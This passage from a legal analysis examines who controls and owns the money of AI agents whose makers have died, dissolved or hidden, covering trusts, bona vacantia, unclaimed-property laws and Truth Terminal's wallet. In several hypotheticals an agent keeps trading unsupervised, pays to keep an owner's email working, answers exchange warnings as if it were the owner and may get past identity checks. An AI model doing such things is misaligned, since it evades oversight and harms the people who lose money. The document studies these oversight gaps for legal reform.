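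The trust deed needs especially careful drafting on shutdown. If the stated purpose is just to keep the agent running, a trustee who switches it off may be in breach of trust, and the enforcer's job would be to get it switched back on. A better deed would make the purpose conditional, for instance by requiring the trustee to run the agent only while it stays within its limits and to stop it when its losses pass a fixed level or a credible complaint arrives. Under Cayman law, the trustee must go to court if the purpose becomes unlawful, impossible or obsolete, unless the deed provides a way to change it. Court proceedings are too slow for an agent that can lose millions of dollars overnight.

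One enforcer may not be able to check both the trust's accounts and the agent's logs. A family solicitor may not understand the logs, and an engineer may not notice that a trustee is overcharging. A trust could appoint two enforcers, one with each skill, and let each name a successor. The deed should give them access to the agent's records as well as the trust's, because a monthly bank statement won't show that the agent has begun to trade in a new way. The deed should also specify who gets any remaining money. If the trust fails and the deed doesn't name a recipient, the property usually goes back to the settlor. If the settlor is a dissolved English company, the Crown may have a claim to it.

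These arrangements would be expensive, so purpose trusts suit an agent with millions of dollars better than one with $5,000. The licensed trustee would charge for the extra work and might refuse it altogether, because few trust companies have staff who can supervise trading software.

### Truth Terminal and its wallet

Truth Terminal is the best-known AI agent whose maker has had to think about these problems. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it from the open-source Llama 70b model and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. He gave it limited freedom to post on X, where it wrote about how ideas spread. Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* reports that its posts inspired a cryptocurrency token, Goatseus Maximus, and that by October 2024 some people considered it the first AI millionaire.

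Much of that money came from strangers. The investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin in the summer of 2024, and people later sent tokens to its wallet on the Solana blockchain. The wallet's holdings changed quickly. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reported that another memecoin, a token whose value rests mostly on a joke, had overtaken Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) as the largest.

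Despite the word "millionaire", the bot could not legally own this money, and in practice it did not control it alone. The Collective Intelligence Project describes Ayrey as its "human operator", and IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* quotes him as saying that he manages the wallet and will transfer it to a legal entity. Truth Terminal is not an ownerless agent, because it has a known maker who can move the money.

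Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* describes Ayrey's private sale of one of the wallet's main holdings, on condition that the buyer's tokens would be "held responsibly". This condition has the same weakness as the Bishop of Durham's instructions, because it is vague and the bot could not sue a buyer who broke it. Ayrey might be able to sue if the condition was part of the contract, but only while he is around and willing to do so.

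Ayrey plans to house the bot and its assets in an organisation called the Truth Collective. If it is to protect the money after he leaves, its rules need to settle who holds the keys, who can dismiss the people in charge, and who can stop the bot. If the strangers' gifts went into a STAR trust, the trustee would also have to keep a record of everyone who put property into it, which is difficult when a donor is known only by a blockchain address. Ayrey could avoid some of this trouble by making the gift himself if he owns the tokens, but a donor who meant to give to the bot and not to him might dispute that he does.

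### Who pays the people the agent harms

A trust is not a legal person either, so anyone it harms must sue the trustee. Under the traditional English rule, the trustee is personally liable for the full amount, even if the trust holds less, but can recover the money from the trust fund if they acted properly. In *Re Raybould* (1900), a trustee was running a dead man's coal mine when the workings damaged neighbouring buildings. The court let the neighbours take their compensation directly from the estate because the trustee had run the mine with reasonable care.

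Under this rule, victims claim against the fund by using the trustee's own right to be repaid from it. If the trustee has lost that right by behaving badly, the victims may lose their claim on the fund too. They would then depend on the trustee's own money and insurance, which may be enough if the trustee is a large trust company but worthless if the trustee is a friend of the founders. STAR trusts follow ordinary trust law wherever the Cayman statute does not change it, so they probably have the same problem.

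Other laws protect trustees more. In Jersey, a person who knew they were dealing with a trustee can claim only against the trust property, while someone who did not know can pursue the trustee personally. This would help strangers who traded with an agent without knowing a trust was involved. Under section 1010 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee pays personally for a wrong only if personally at fault, but the victim can still sue the trustee in that role and collect from the fund. In the version Maine enacted, a trust deed cannot override the rights of outsiders under this part of the code.

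A trust gives the test agent's victims someone to sue, but they would still need a legal claim, and English law is reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses. They would have a stronger case against the trustee than against founders who left five years ago, because the trustee runs the agent, receives the complaints and can act on them. The case would be stronger still if the trustee had ignored three warnings. People with a contract would be in a better position than other victims, because they could sue for breach without proving negligence.

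The victims would still need their own lawyer, because the enforcer's duty is to the trust's purpose. Paying them $3.0 million might end that purpose, so a conscientious enforcer could feel bound to oppose their claim. *STAR enforcer* (Peedom, 2025) discusses a case in which an enforcer took the unusual step of seeking legal costs from beneficiaries whose conduct had proved expensive for the trust. The victims, who are not beneficiaries, can hardly expect gentler treatment.

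The settlor could change this by making compensation one of the trust's purposes. Cayman law allows any number of lawful purposes, so a deed could require the trustee to keep a reserve, buy insurance and pay valid claims before anything else. The enforcer would then have a duty to see that the trustee paid. In Delaware, victims might be able to ask the court to appoint an enforcer, since the statute allows such requests from people whose interest in the declared purpose goes beyond the general public's. But a Delaware deed can rule this out, and a settlor who wanted to protect the agent's money would have good reason to do so.

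### The test agent with a trust in place

If, in version A, the company had transferred the agent and its $3.0 million to a Cayman STAR trust a year before the dissolution, the money would no longer have been the company's, and the dissolution would not have affected it. A licensed trustee would have been responsible for the agent, and an enforcer would have had the right to inspect the trustee's records. The trustee could also have switched the agent off, provided the founders had handed over the server password. This power may be the trust's most valuable benefit to the victims, because a trustee who stopped the agent after the first $500,000 of losses would have spared them the other $4.5 million.

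If the trustee failed to stop it and the victims proved their claim for $5.0 million, a trustee who controlled all the assets could pay them 60 cents in the dollar, less legal costs and the trustee's own fees. Without the bitcoin key, the trustee could reach only $2.1 million, or 42 cents in the dollar. The victims could get the rest only if the trustee was personally liable and could afford to pay. A professional trustee would foresee this risk and would probably insist on running the agent through a separate company that the trust owned.

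The founders would be safer with a trust than without one. They could point out that they had left the agent with a regulated business, spending limits and an independent enforcer, which is close to what a court might expect of a reasonable founder. The trust would not excuse a defect they had built into the agent and kept from the trustee. They also could not use it to strip the company of money it might owe. Under section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986, an English court can undo a gift made to put assets beyond the reach of people who have, or may later have, a claim against the giver.

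In version B there is no trust, because nobody signed a deed. A person who discovers the agent can't create a trust for it afterwards, since they don't own the money. The Cayman court can appoint an enforcer only for a trust that already exists in writing. A government could require every owner to set up a trust before releasing an agent that can spend money on its own. But an owner who wanted to stay hidden would ignore the requirement, and a licensed trustee would have to ask for the owner's name, which such an owner won't give.

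## Bona vacantia: the Crown takes what no one owns

Many owners will die or close their companies without arranging for anyone to take over an AI agent. Under English law, property without an owner passes by default to the Crown as bona vacantia, Latin for "vacant goods". In most of England and Wales, an official called the Treasury Solicitor collects it, and the income goes to the Treasury, according to the Government Legal Department's *Accounts for the Crown's Nominee for the year ended 31 March 2024*. In Cornwall, the property goes to the Duchy of Cornwall, the estate of the heir to the throne, and in Lancashire it goes to the Duchy of Lancaster, the King's estate.

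### Death, dissolution and failed trusts

Access to Law's *Bona Vacantia* lists three usual sources of ownerless property: people who die without a will or known relatives, dissolved companies, and failed trusts. The source affects whether the former owner's debts survive, which matters to anyone an agent has harmed.

When someone dies without a will, their property goes to their spouse or to relatives on a list that extends to cousins. If they have no spouse or listed relatives, the Crown takes what remains after the estate has paid its debts. Those debts can include compensation for harm caused by the dead person's carelessness, even if the harm happens after the death.

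When a company dissolves, its assets pass to the Crown but its liabilities are "normally extinguished", according to the Government Legal Department's guide *Bona vacantia dissolved companies (BVC1)*. Suppose a sole trader and a company in Leeds run identical agents that harm people. If the trader dies without relatives, the victims can claim from the estate ahead of the Crown. If the company dissolves, the Crown takes its money and the victims normally have no one to claim from.

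When a trust fails, its property usually goes back to the people who provided it, but the Crown takes it if they meant to part with it for good.

### Judges look for another owner first

The West Sussex police force had a fund for its officers' widows and children. The force merged into a larger one on 1 January 1968, which left the fund with about £35,000 and no members. In the Chancery Division's *In re West Sussex Constabulary's Widows, Children and Benevolent (1930) Fund Trusts* (1971), the judge, Goff, decided who owned the money according to where it had come from.

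The officers' own subscriptions went to the Crown. The officers had paid under a contract that promised benefits to their families, so they could not get the money back as if they had put it into a trust, though Goff left open a claim under the contract. The Crown also took the raffle money, because ticket buyers had received what they paid for, and the coins from collecting boxes, because the givers had parted with them for good. Named donors and the estates of people who had left legacies got their share back, because they had given for one clear purpose that no longer existed. Nobody could match each pound in the account to a giver, so Goff divided the surplus in proportion to its sources.

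The Crown did not receive the surplus of a similar police fund in *Re Bucks Constabulary Widows and Orphans Fund Friendly Society (No 2)* (1979). The judge, Walton, held that the people who were members when the society ended shared the surplus equally. He relied partly on the legislation for friendly societies, but he also thought that members of any association own its property under their contract with each other, whatever the association is for. He said the Crown would take the property of a society with only one member left, since nobody can associate with themselves. The High Court later rejected this exception in *Hanchett-Stamford v Attorney General and another (Barclays Bank Trust Co Ltd intervening)* (2008), where, according to WLR Daily, the sole surviving member of an association took its assets ahead of the Crown.

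These cases give some guidance on payments to an AI agent. Someone who buys a market analysis from an agent is like the buyer of a raffle ticket and has no reason to expect the money back. Someone who sends an agent a small anonymous tip is like a person who puts a coin in a collecting box. A named donor who pays for a particular project has a better claim to the money if the project fails. Marc Andreessen might be in that position if he attached a clear enough purpose to his gift to Truth Terminal. If a group ran an agent together as a club, the members would probably own its money between them.

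The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an ownerless agent has no trustee for a court to instruct. The police funds had trustees, and the court only had to tell them whom to pay.

### What the Crown receives from a dissolved company

Section 1012 of the Companies Act 2006 passes to the Crown "all property and rights whatsoever" that a company had immediately before its dissolution. Nobody has to apply or notify the Treasury Solicitor for the Crown to take title. The section covers property that someone else held on trust for the company, such as coins at an exchange whose terms create a trust. It excludes property that the company held on trust for others, so the Crown would not take customers' coins that an agent was looking after on trust.

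The Crown also gets the software. According to its guide *Buy intellectual property (BVC8)*, the Government Legal Department sells a dissolved company's intellectual property at market value, with no guarantee that the Crown had the right to sell it. Someone could therefore buy the copyright in an agent's code while a copy of the agent kept trading on a server the buyer could not reach.

Section 1012 applies to what the company had when it dissolved, but an agent can go on earning after that. If an agent had $1 million when its company dissolved and traded it up to $3 million, the Crown could probably claim all of it, because English law generally lets owners claim whatever someone exchanges their property for. The Crown's claim to fees that strangers paid for later work is more doubtful, because the company never owned them. The Crown could argue that the fees belong to it because it owned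 the software that earned them, much as Fagan would give a calf to the owner of the cow. No English court seems to have decided the point.

### Selling or disclaiming the property

Anyone can tell the Treasury Solicitor about an asset. Which office deals with it depends on the company's last registered office and the asset's location. If these are in different places, the registered office usually takes precedence. The Crown then normally sells the asset for its full market value or disclaims it (gives up title to it).

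The Government Legal Department will not manage or insure an asset, or take formal possession of it before a sale, and it will not sell an asset if the sale isn't worth the cost. These limits make sense for an empty flat or an old trademark, which can stay on a list until a buyer appears, but an AI agent can spend the money it holds in the meantime.

The law also discourages the Crown from taking control of ownerless property, though doing so would help victims most. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, the Crown is not liable for harm just because property has passed to it automatically, but it loses that protection once it takes possession or control. An official who obtained the password to an agent's server might have to answer for what the agent did next. Taking possession can also waive the Crown's right to disclaim the property, in which case the official could not give it up.

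The Treasury Solicitor disclaims property by signing a notice and publishing it in the official *Gazette*. The notice must come within three years of the Treasury Solicitor learning that the Crown may own the property. A person with an interest in the property can demand a decision, which normally shortens the limit to 12 months. After a disclaimer, the law treats the property as if the Crown had never owned it, and the company's rights in it end.

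The Government Legal Department usually disclaims assets that are under litigation or carry potential liabilities. Money held by an AI agent whose victims are making claims fits both descriptions, so a lawsuit over the money could prompt the Crown to disclaim it.

The victims would not automatically benefit. Under section 1017 of the Companies Act 2006, a court can order disclaimed property to be transferred to someone entitled to it. A person whose bitcoin the agent had taken might qualify. Someone who lost money because the agent's trades moved the market has at best a claim for compensation, which is not an interest in any particular coin. If no one gets such an order, the Act does not specify who owns the disclaimed bitcoin, though it might belong to whoever next takes control of it.

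### How a creditor brings the company back

A creditor's main remedy is to restore the company. The government guide *Claiming money or property from a dissolved company* says someone the company owes money can get a court order to do this. The Companies Act also allows anyone with a potential legal claim against the company to apply, so victims do not need to win their case first. They generally have six years from the dissolution to apply. Claims for personal injury have no such limit, but the test agent's victims have lost only money.

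The law treats a restored company as if it had never dissolved, and any property the Crown still has becomes the company's again. If the Crown has already sold an asset, the buyer keeps it and the Crown pays the company the sale price, less its costs. If the company's tokens doubled in value after the sale, it would miss the gain.

The founders would also become directors again, with the duties involved, which could be an unpleasant surprise five years later. If the company could not pay its debts, a creditor could ask the court to wind it up. A liquidator would then take charge, collect the assets and share them among the creditors. The liquidator could demand the exchange balance in the company's name. The liquidator would also finally have both a reason and the authority to stop the agent, and could do so by telling the hosting company to switch off the server.

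The victims would still need a valid claim, and the restored company could argue, as its founders could, that it owed strangers no duty to prevent purely financial losses. People who had traded directly with the agent might have a stronger claim. Because the company would count as having existed throughout, they could argue that the agent was its tool and had made contracts on its behalf.

Founders can restore a company that the registrar struck off by applying to the registrar, which is cheaper than going to court but requires the Crown's consent. They might do this if they had left $3 million behind by mistake and no one was suing. If the agent also faced claims of $5 million, the founders would have little reason to revive the company, since its creditors would be entitled to everything. Former shareholders can also ask the Crown for a discretionary grant from the company's money. The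 government's guide mentions no equivalent grant for strangers whom the company harmed, although the Crown could refuse to pay the founders.

### Cryptoassets in the guidance and the 2025 Act

The official guide to dissolved companies says that any asset can become bona vacantia. Its examples include land, bank accounts and patents, but not cryptoassets, and the Government Legal Department does not appear to have published separate guidance on them. The department's *Send a cash balance to the Treasury Solicitor (CB1)* tells people who have a dissolved company's cash to send a cheque or make a bank transfer, so it would not help someone who wanted to hand over a crypto wallet's seed phrase.

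The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which came into force on 2 December 2025, makes it much easier to say that section 1012 covers a dissolved company's bitcoin. Before the Act, a former director could have argued that bitcoin did not pass to the Crown because it was not property, though English judges had mostly rejected that view. The Law Commission describes the Act as following the direction of recent cases and removing the remaining uncertainty (*The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*). The Act's only substantive provision (Yang, 2025, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*) does not provide a way to collect the bitcoin.

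Scotland has gone further with the Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026, whose main rules took effect in July 2026. Under the Act, a person who controls a digital asset is presumed to own it unless someone shows otherwise. An AI agent can't use this presumption because it applies only to a "person", which the Scottish Government's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill Policy Memorandum* (2025) explains could be a human being or a legally recognised body such as a company.

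The Scottish Act also protects people who buy a digital asset in good faith from someone who does not own it, but the protection is written for cases where a "person" transferred control to the buyer. If an ownerless agent sells a coin that belongs to the Crown, the buyer may not be protected, because no person transferred control. A court could avoid this result by treating the agent as the tool of whoever set it running, but that is harder when nobody knows who that was.

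### Coins that no legal person has owned

Most of the money an agent controls once belonged to somebody. But an agent could also mine new coins, which a blockchain issues as a reward for computing work. If the agent has no owner, those coins may never have belonged to any legal person.

Under Scots law, property that has lost its owner goes to the Crown, while a thing that has never had an owner, such as a wild rabbit, belongs to the first person to take it. The Scottish Government's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) use newly mined coins to illustrate how someone can become a digital asset's first owner. The example assumes a human miner. If an ownerless agent mined a coin, the same reasoning suggests that the coin would belong to the first person to get control of it, not to the Crown.

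English law is less clear. The Government Legal Department's *Bona Vacantia* says the Treasury Solicitor collects "other various ownerless goods" as well as estates and company assets. That phrase seems wide enough to include almost anything, but the leading cases concern property that once had an owner, where a court could see how the owner's rights had ended. They do not establish that the Crown gets whatever a machine produces on its own. Payments from strangers are an easier case, because the payers owned the money first. If they gave it up for good, the reasoning about collecting boxes supports the Crown's claim.

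### Which country's state takes the coins

Several states could claim the same coins. English courts have faced similar disputes over the property of foreigners who died in their own countries without relatives. In *Re Barnett's Trusts* (1902), Austria claimed money in England as ownerless property. It lost to the Crown because a state's right to seize ownerless goods stops at its borders. In *Re Maldonado* (1954), Spain won because Spanish law made the state the dead woman's heir, so it inherited as a relative would have.

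The same limit applies to companies. The Isle of Man Government's *Property of Dissolved Companies* explains that its claim to a company's foreign assets depends on the law of the place where those assets are. The Government Legal Department does not deal with foreign assets, even though section 1012 contains no such restriction.

A bitcoin has no obvious location, because copies of its ledger exist in many countries. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), an English judge accepted an argument that a cryptoasset is located where its owner is domiciled, and later cases have considered the owner's place of residence. This approach works for coins held by a dissolved English company, because the company was in England until it was dissolved. It fails if the coins have no known owner, because a court would have to identify the owner to locate the coins, and locate the coins to know which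 state could claim them.

A court could instead look to the country where the agent's server is located, but an agent can move to another server in minutes. The country where the stablecoin's issuer or the exchange is based is a more reliable test, because a court can find those companies and they can comply with an order. If the money is bitcoin, other states would in practice struggle to take it from the first state to obtain the key.

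### Arguments for the rule

One clear advantage of bona vacantia over a trust is that it requires no planning. Even if the founders have forgotten about the agent, the Crown gets title on the day the company dissolves, so the money always has an owner and nobody needs to search for an heir or a buyer. If a thief later copies the agent's key, the Crown can sue as owner. An exchange that wants to close the account can safely pay the Crown.

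The rule can also stop an agent from using accounts that a company operates for it. In *Our Policies*, the King's and Lord Treasurer's Remembrancer (KLTR), Scotland's equivalent of the Treasury Solicitor, tells banks to freeze a dissolved Scottish company's account immediately and send the money to KLTR. It may also ask a bank to account for payments made after the dissolution. If exchanges faced the same demand, they would have a reason to check company registers and close the accounts of dissolved companies.

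It also prevents founders from dissolving a company and quietly keeping what its agent controls. This deterrent works best when the agent has more money than its victims are owed. Founders whose company has $3 million and faces $5 million of claims lose nothing when the Crown takes the $3 million, because they would not have kept it anyway. Victims have some protection because they can ask a court to restore the company, but they have to know that it existed, pay for the application and act within six years.

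The search for an owner is unnecessary only for dissolved companies, because the public register records when their ownership ended. For money that belongs to a missing individual, KLTR expects evidence that someone tried to trace the person. Someone has to pay for that search, and an anonymous wallet offers very few leads.

### Version A, where the company has been dissolved

If the test agent's $3.0 million belonged to the English company when it dissolved, or came from trading with money that did, English law would give the Crown title to all of it immediately. The Crown would still have to collect the money, which is harder.

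| Asset | Amount | What the Crown would need to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin | $1.8 million | The issuer's help in freezing the tokens and replacing or redeeming them |
| Bitcoin | $0.9 million | The key, which only the agent has |
| US exchange balance | $0.3 million | The exchange's agreement that English law applies |

The Crown could collect at most $2.1 million. It might get only the $1.8 million in stablecoins, since the Treasury Solicitor could treat the exchange balance as a foreign asset and an American state might claim it. The bitcoin would belong to the Crown, but the agent would still control it. Officials could sell the Crown's title, though few buyers would pay much for bitcoin they could not move.

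If the Crown kept the $2.1 million, the victims would get nothing from it, because the company's debts did not pass with its assets. If the Crown disclaimed the money, they would still have no right to it. To be paid from the agent's assets, they would have to restore the company within six years and prove their claim. A liquidator who collected the $2.1 million could then pay them 42 cents, before costs, for each dollar of their $5.0 million in losses.

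Nobody would have to supervise the agent in the meantime. The benefit of the company's contracts passes to the Crown, so officials could perhaps ask the hosting company to end the agent's service. But they have no duty to do so and may not know the agent exists. Until someone acts, the agent can keep paying for its server with money that legally belongs to the Crown.

### Version B, where no one finds a maker

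In version B, the Crown would struggle to show that the money has no owner. There is no record of a dissolution or a death, and an owner who is alive and hiding still owns the money. In *Re Gillingham Bus Disaster Fund* (1958), a judge held that money from unidentified donors still belonged to them and that the trustees should pay it into court if they could not find the donors. Goff disagreed about the collecting boxes because he thought those donors had given up their money, which a hidden owner has not done.

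Scottish practice is more flexible. KLTR accepts some money owed to people who cannot be traced and will normally consider refunds for ten years. An exchange in Scotland might be able to hand over an abandoned balance on this basis. But the test agent's exchange is American, and the policy covers cash that someone already has and wants to pass on, so it would not help anyone reach the bitcoin.

Even if the Crown established a claim to the $2.1 million, the victims would be paid only if the Crown chose to pay them, because they could not restore a company that no one can name. Parliament could give them a right to payment by making the Crown take an agent's assets subject to the claims of people the agent has harmed, much as it takes a dead person's estate after the debts are paid. The victims would then recover up to 42 cents in the dollar without finding the maker. Parliament would have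 to decide which losses count and who investigates them. It would also need to give an official the power to stop the agent, and protect that official from liability for trying to stop it.

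## Unclaimed-property law: the state keeps assets for a missing owner

An American state can take over the balance in an inactive cryptocurrency exchange account without proving that the balance has no owner. Every state has an unclaimed-property law, which requires businesses to hand over assets when the owner has not been in touch for years. The state keeps the assets until the owner or the owner's heirs claim them. Most of this property is ordinary, such as old bank balances and uncashed pay cheques, but some states have recently amended their laws to cover cryptocurrency explicitly.

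### Escheat and custody

Escheat is an older rule under which the state becomes the owner. In medieval England, land went back to the Crown if the tenant died without an heir. American states apply the same idea to the money and goods of people who die with no will and no heirs, and have no duty to return what they take. Their title is much like the Crown's title to ownerless goods.

Unclaimed-property law normally gives the state custody of the property but leaves title with the owner. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act* (2016), a model law that states can adopt or adapt, illustrates the difference between custody and title with a dispute over US savings bonds. In 2012, a federal appeals court refused to let New Jersey take custody of unclaimed bonds because the US Treasury was already keeping the money for their owners. The Treasury accepted that it would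 have to pay a state that had taken title to the bonds by escheat.

California uses the word "escheat" to mean custody of unclaimed property. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 822* (2025), an analysis of the state's new law on digital assets, explains that the state does not own the property it collects and that owners can claim it at any time.

If nobody can identify the owner, custody and escheat have almost the same result. The Uniform Law Commission accepts that the state in effect becomes the owner of such property, and thinks the public, not the business holding the money, should get the windfall. One estimate put the states' combined holdings at more than $40 billion in 2011, and much of what Delaware collects arrives without a name or a usable address.

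### How an account becomes unclaimed

The process depends on a holder, which the uniform act defines as a person with a duty to keep property for its owner or to pay or deliver it to the owner. An exchange that holds a customer's balance is a typical example. The person named in the holder's records is the "apparent owner", even if someone else has since acquired the property.

After a dormancy period, the law presumes that the owner has abandoned the property. Under the uniform act, this period is 15 years for traveller's cheques, one year for unpaid wages and three years for most other things. The act counts virtual currency as property but sets no special period for it, so the three-year period applies. The period restarts whenever the owner shows an interest in the property, for instance by writing to the holder or logging in.

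Suppose the owner of a $10,000 exchange balance logs in for the last time on 1 March 2027. Under the uniform act, the balance would be presumed abandoned on 1 March 2030. If the exchange planned to report it on 31 October 2030, just before the deadline, it would have to mail the owner a warning between early May and the start of September. It would hand the balance to the state when it filed the report. The state would then write to the owner, if it had an address, and add the owner's name to a searchable public database.

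A holder that follows these steps in good faith is no longer liable to the owner, and the state must defend it if the owner sues. A holder that ignores them faces an audit, interest and penalties. States often pay private auditors a share of what they find, typically 10% to 15%, which gives the auditors a strong incentive to look for unclaimed property.

### Cryptocurrency in California and Arizona

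California's SB 822 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *California Provides for Escheating of Digital Financial Assets*, 2025). Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, told a hearing that companies did not know how to report abandoned cryptocurrency (CalMatters transcript). The law covers digital assets that a business holds or owes (GovBuddy, *SB 822*, 2025). An exchange must transfer the same type and amount of coin to the state's chosen custodian without selling it first.

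The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2749* (2025) also requires delivery of the coins themselves. The state can have its custodian stake them, which means committing them to help run a blockchain in return for rewards. If no one claims the coins within three years, the rewards and any free tokens received for holding them go into a state reserve fund, but the coins do not.

| | Uniform act | California | Arizona |
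|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the three years | The owner's right to demand the asset, or a later sign of interest | A returned message, or the last act of ownership if the business sends no messages or can't track failed delivery | A returned message |
| What the business delivers | The property, with no special rule for coins | The coins, unsold | The coins, unsold |
| When the state sells | It may sell after three years | It must sell 18 to 20 months after the business files its report | It must sell within three years of receiving the coins |

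In California, an owner who claims the coins before the state sells them gets them back, but an owner who claims them later gets only the net proceeds. Someone whose bitcoin sold for $60,000 would receive about that much even if the price had since doubled. *Who Stole My Bitcoin?!* (Arntsen, 2021) criticises "states trying to snatch their citizens' Bitcoins". The criticism has some force, since many people buy bitcoin intending to leave it alone. Selling protects owners if the price falls, but they did not ask for that protection.

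### Which state takes the money

An exchange may have customers in every state, a head office in one and its registration in another. The rule for deciding which state may take unclaimed property comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas v. New Jersey* (1965), a dispute over $26,461.65 that the Sun Oil Company owed to about 1,730 people who had never collected it.

Texas argued that the money should go to the state with the closest connection to each debt, and that this was always Texas. New Jersey claimed the money because Sun was incorporated there, and Pennsylvania because Sun had its main offices there. The court adopted a rule that Florida had suggested. The state of the owner's last known address in the company's records has the first claim. If the records show no address, or that state has no law for taking the property, the company's state of incorporation can take it, but a state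 with a better claim can recover it later.

The U.S. Supreme Court chose this rule because a debt belongs to the person who is owed the money and because an address is easy to check. Justice Stewart objected that the rule rewarded "the one place where we know the creditor is not". The Court's final decree applied the same order of priority to custody as to escheat.

If the owner's address is abroad, the holder's home state can take the property under the uniform act when the owner's country has no law for taking custody of it. *Texas v. New Jersey* did not decide this point, and the Uniform Law Commission notes that some people dispute it.

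### Arguments for using these laws

Unclaimed-property law has a large advantage over bona vacantia when an owner is hiding. An American state only has to show that the owner has been silent for long enough, while the English Crown has to show that the property has no owner. If the owner turns up later, the state returns the property, so a mistake does less damage.

The laws also already cover exchanges. A legislature would not need to define an AI agent, set up a register or decide whether software can own anything. The uniform act requires holders to keep records for ten years, which could help victims and investigators trace the person who opened an account. A hidden owner who wanted the money back would have to come forward and prove a right to it, which would give the people harmed by the agent someone to sue.

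### Wallets that have no holder

These laws work through businesses, so they do not reach a wallet whose key only the agent has. The agent cannot be the holder because it is not a legal person. The computers that run the bitcoin network record the balance but owe the owner nothing. The hosting company has the machine, but it cannot read a sealed key or move the coins. That hardly seems like possession, and the company has no duty to deliver the coins to anyone.

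In California and Arizona, a business that has only part of the key to an asset must keep the asset until it can get the rest. California also gives the business 60 days to try to obtain enough parts to move the coins. This could matter for an agent whose wallet needs a service provider's signature. The provider could not send the coins to the state without the agent's part of the key, but its duty to keep them gives it a good reason to stop signing the agent's payments.

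### An agent that keeps the account active

An AI agent may trade through its exchange account every few minutes. Those trades stop the dormancy period only if they count as acts of the owner.

The uniform act presumes that an owner's "agent or other representative" acts for the owner. In law, an agent is ordinarily a person with authority to act for someone else, such as an accountant, so this presumption probably does not cover software. But the act also counts activity that the owner directs as a sign of the owner's interest in the property. While the owner is alive and using the AI agent as a tool, its trades should count, as a standing order at a bank does.

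The argument is much weaker once the owner has died or dissolved. The Uniform Law Commission explains that a sign of interest must be evidence that the owner is aware of the property, and a trade that software makes four years after its owner's death is not evidence of that. The act counts automatic deposits and withdrawals that an owner authorised earlier, but only for accounts at banks and similar institutions, and most exchanges are not banks.

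California's law is more generous to an absent owner. A recurring transaction counts if the owner authorised it beforehand, so a weekly purchase of bitcoin could keep a dead customer's account active. It is less clear that a general instruction to make a profit authorises each trade an agent later chooses. Arizona's list of qualifying acts includes "conducting a transaction" and logging in, without specifying who must do them. Arizona also excludes property whose owner has a current business relationship with the holder, and an exchange could easily think it has such a relationship with a customer whose account made a trade that morning.

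The legal answer may not matter in practice, because the exchange sees only a correct password and a stream of orders, and has no reason to suspect that the customer is dead. If a state considered the property abandoned, it would have to prove that under the uniform act.

The agent might also prevent the period from starting. In Arizona, the three years begin when a message to the owner comes back undelivered. The agent can keep the owner's email address accepting messages by paying for it. If the agent also reads the inbox, it could answer the exchange's warning, and the exchange might record the reply as the owner's.

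An exchange that discovers its customer is a dissolved company may be able to deliver the balance to the state early, even while the agent is still trading. The uniform act allows early delivery if the holder notifies the owner, files a report and gets the state's consent. If the state does not reply within 30 days, the law treats it as having agreed. The act does not require early delivery, and the exchange would lose a customer who pays fees.

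A legislature could close most of the gap by requiring a human to confirm ownership of any software-operated account every three years. California already has a form for owners to sign and return. The exchange would have to check who signed it, since an agent can fill in a form.

### Custody of the money without control of the agent

A state that takes an agent's exchange balance gets the money or coins, but not the software or the server contract, and it takes on no duty to monitor the agent. Losing the account and its contents may slow the agent down, but it can keep trading from its other wallets. It could also open an account elsewhere if it could get past the identity checks.

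California is planning to fund an office that looks after assets. The State Controller expects to need five new posts in 2026–27 and 13 by 2029–30, at a cost of $1.8 million a year by then. The California Senate Rules Committee lists their work as managing the assets, keeping the accounts and paying claims. The Controller does not know how much unclaimed cryptocurrency there is, so even this work may need more people.

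Unclaimed-property laws also act slowly. At least three years must normally pass before the state gets anything, but an agent can do most of its damage in a night. The laws are therefore better suited to dealing with money an agent has left behind than to stopping an agent that is still running.

### Whether a stablecoin issuer is a holder

A stablecoin issuer may owe money to people it has never met. The federal GENIUS Act of 2025 defines a payment stablecoin as one the issuer will redeem for a fixed amount, such as $1, and requires the issuer to hold at least a dollar of reserves for each dollar of coins. These rules, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026), will apply by 18 January 2027 at the latest, according to *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*.

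The wording of state laws gives some support for treating the issuer as a holder. The uniform act covers anyone with a duty to pay the owner, and its definition of property includes fixed interests that a business has "issued". California's definition includes anyone who is "indebted to another". If several businesses are involved, the Uniform Law Commission would treat the one with the main duty to the owner as the holder. If the coins are in the agent's own wallet, only the issuer could be the holder.

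Traveller's cheques are a useful comparison. The company that sells one promises to pay whoever properly presents it and may not know who that will be. It still has to report the cheque if nobody has cashed it after 15 years.

If the issuer's terms let only approved customers redeem coins, it may owe the agent's owner nothing until that person passes an identity check. A state could answer that, under the uniform act, property is payable even if the owner never asks for it or produces the right documents. Businesses and states have argued for years about how far a state's claim can exceed the owner's.

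If the issuer paid the state $1.8 million and left the coins in the agent's wallet, the agent could still spend them, and whoever received them could ask the issuer for the same dollars. The uniform act lets a holder of unclaimed property, here the issuer, reclaim money from the state if it later pays someone it reasonably believes is entitled to it, but freezing the coins first would be safer. The issuer would also need grounds to believe the coins were dormant, which is difficult if the blockchain shows the agent paying with them every day.

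The Utah Legislature's House Bill 519 (2026) takes a narrower approach. It lists stablecoins as digital assets, but only if they are in an account or wallet that the owner maintains with a holder. That definition covers an exchange that keeps a customer's coins, but not an issuer whose coins are in a wallet the agent runs for itself. No court appears to have decided whether such an issuer is a holder under the broader laws. An issuer that must redeem a coin for anyone who presents it looks like a holder under the uniform act, while one that deals only with approved customers can reasonably argue that it is not.

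### The test agent under these laws

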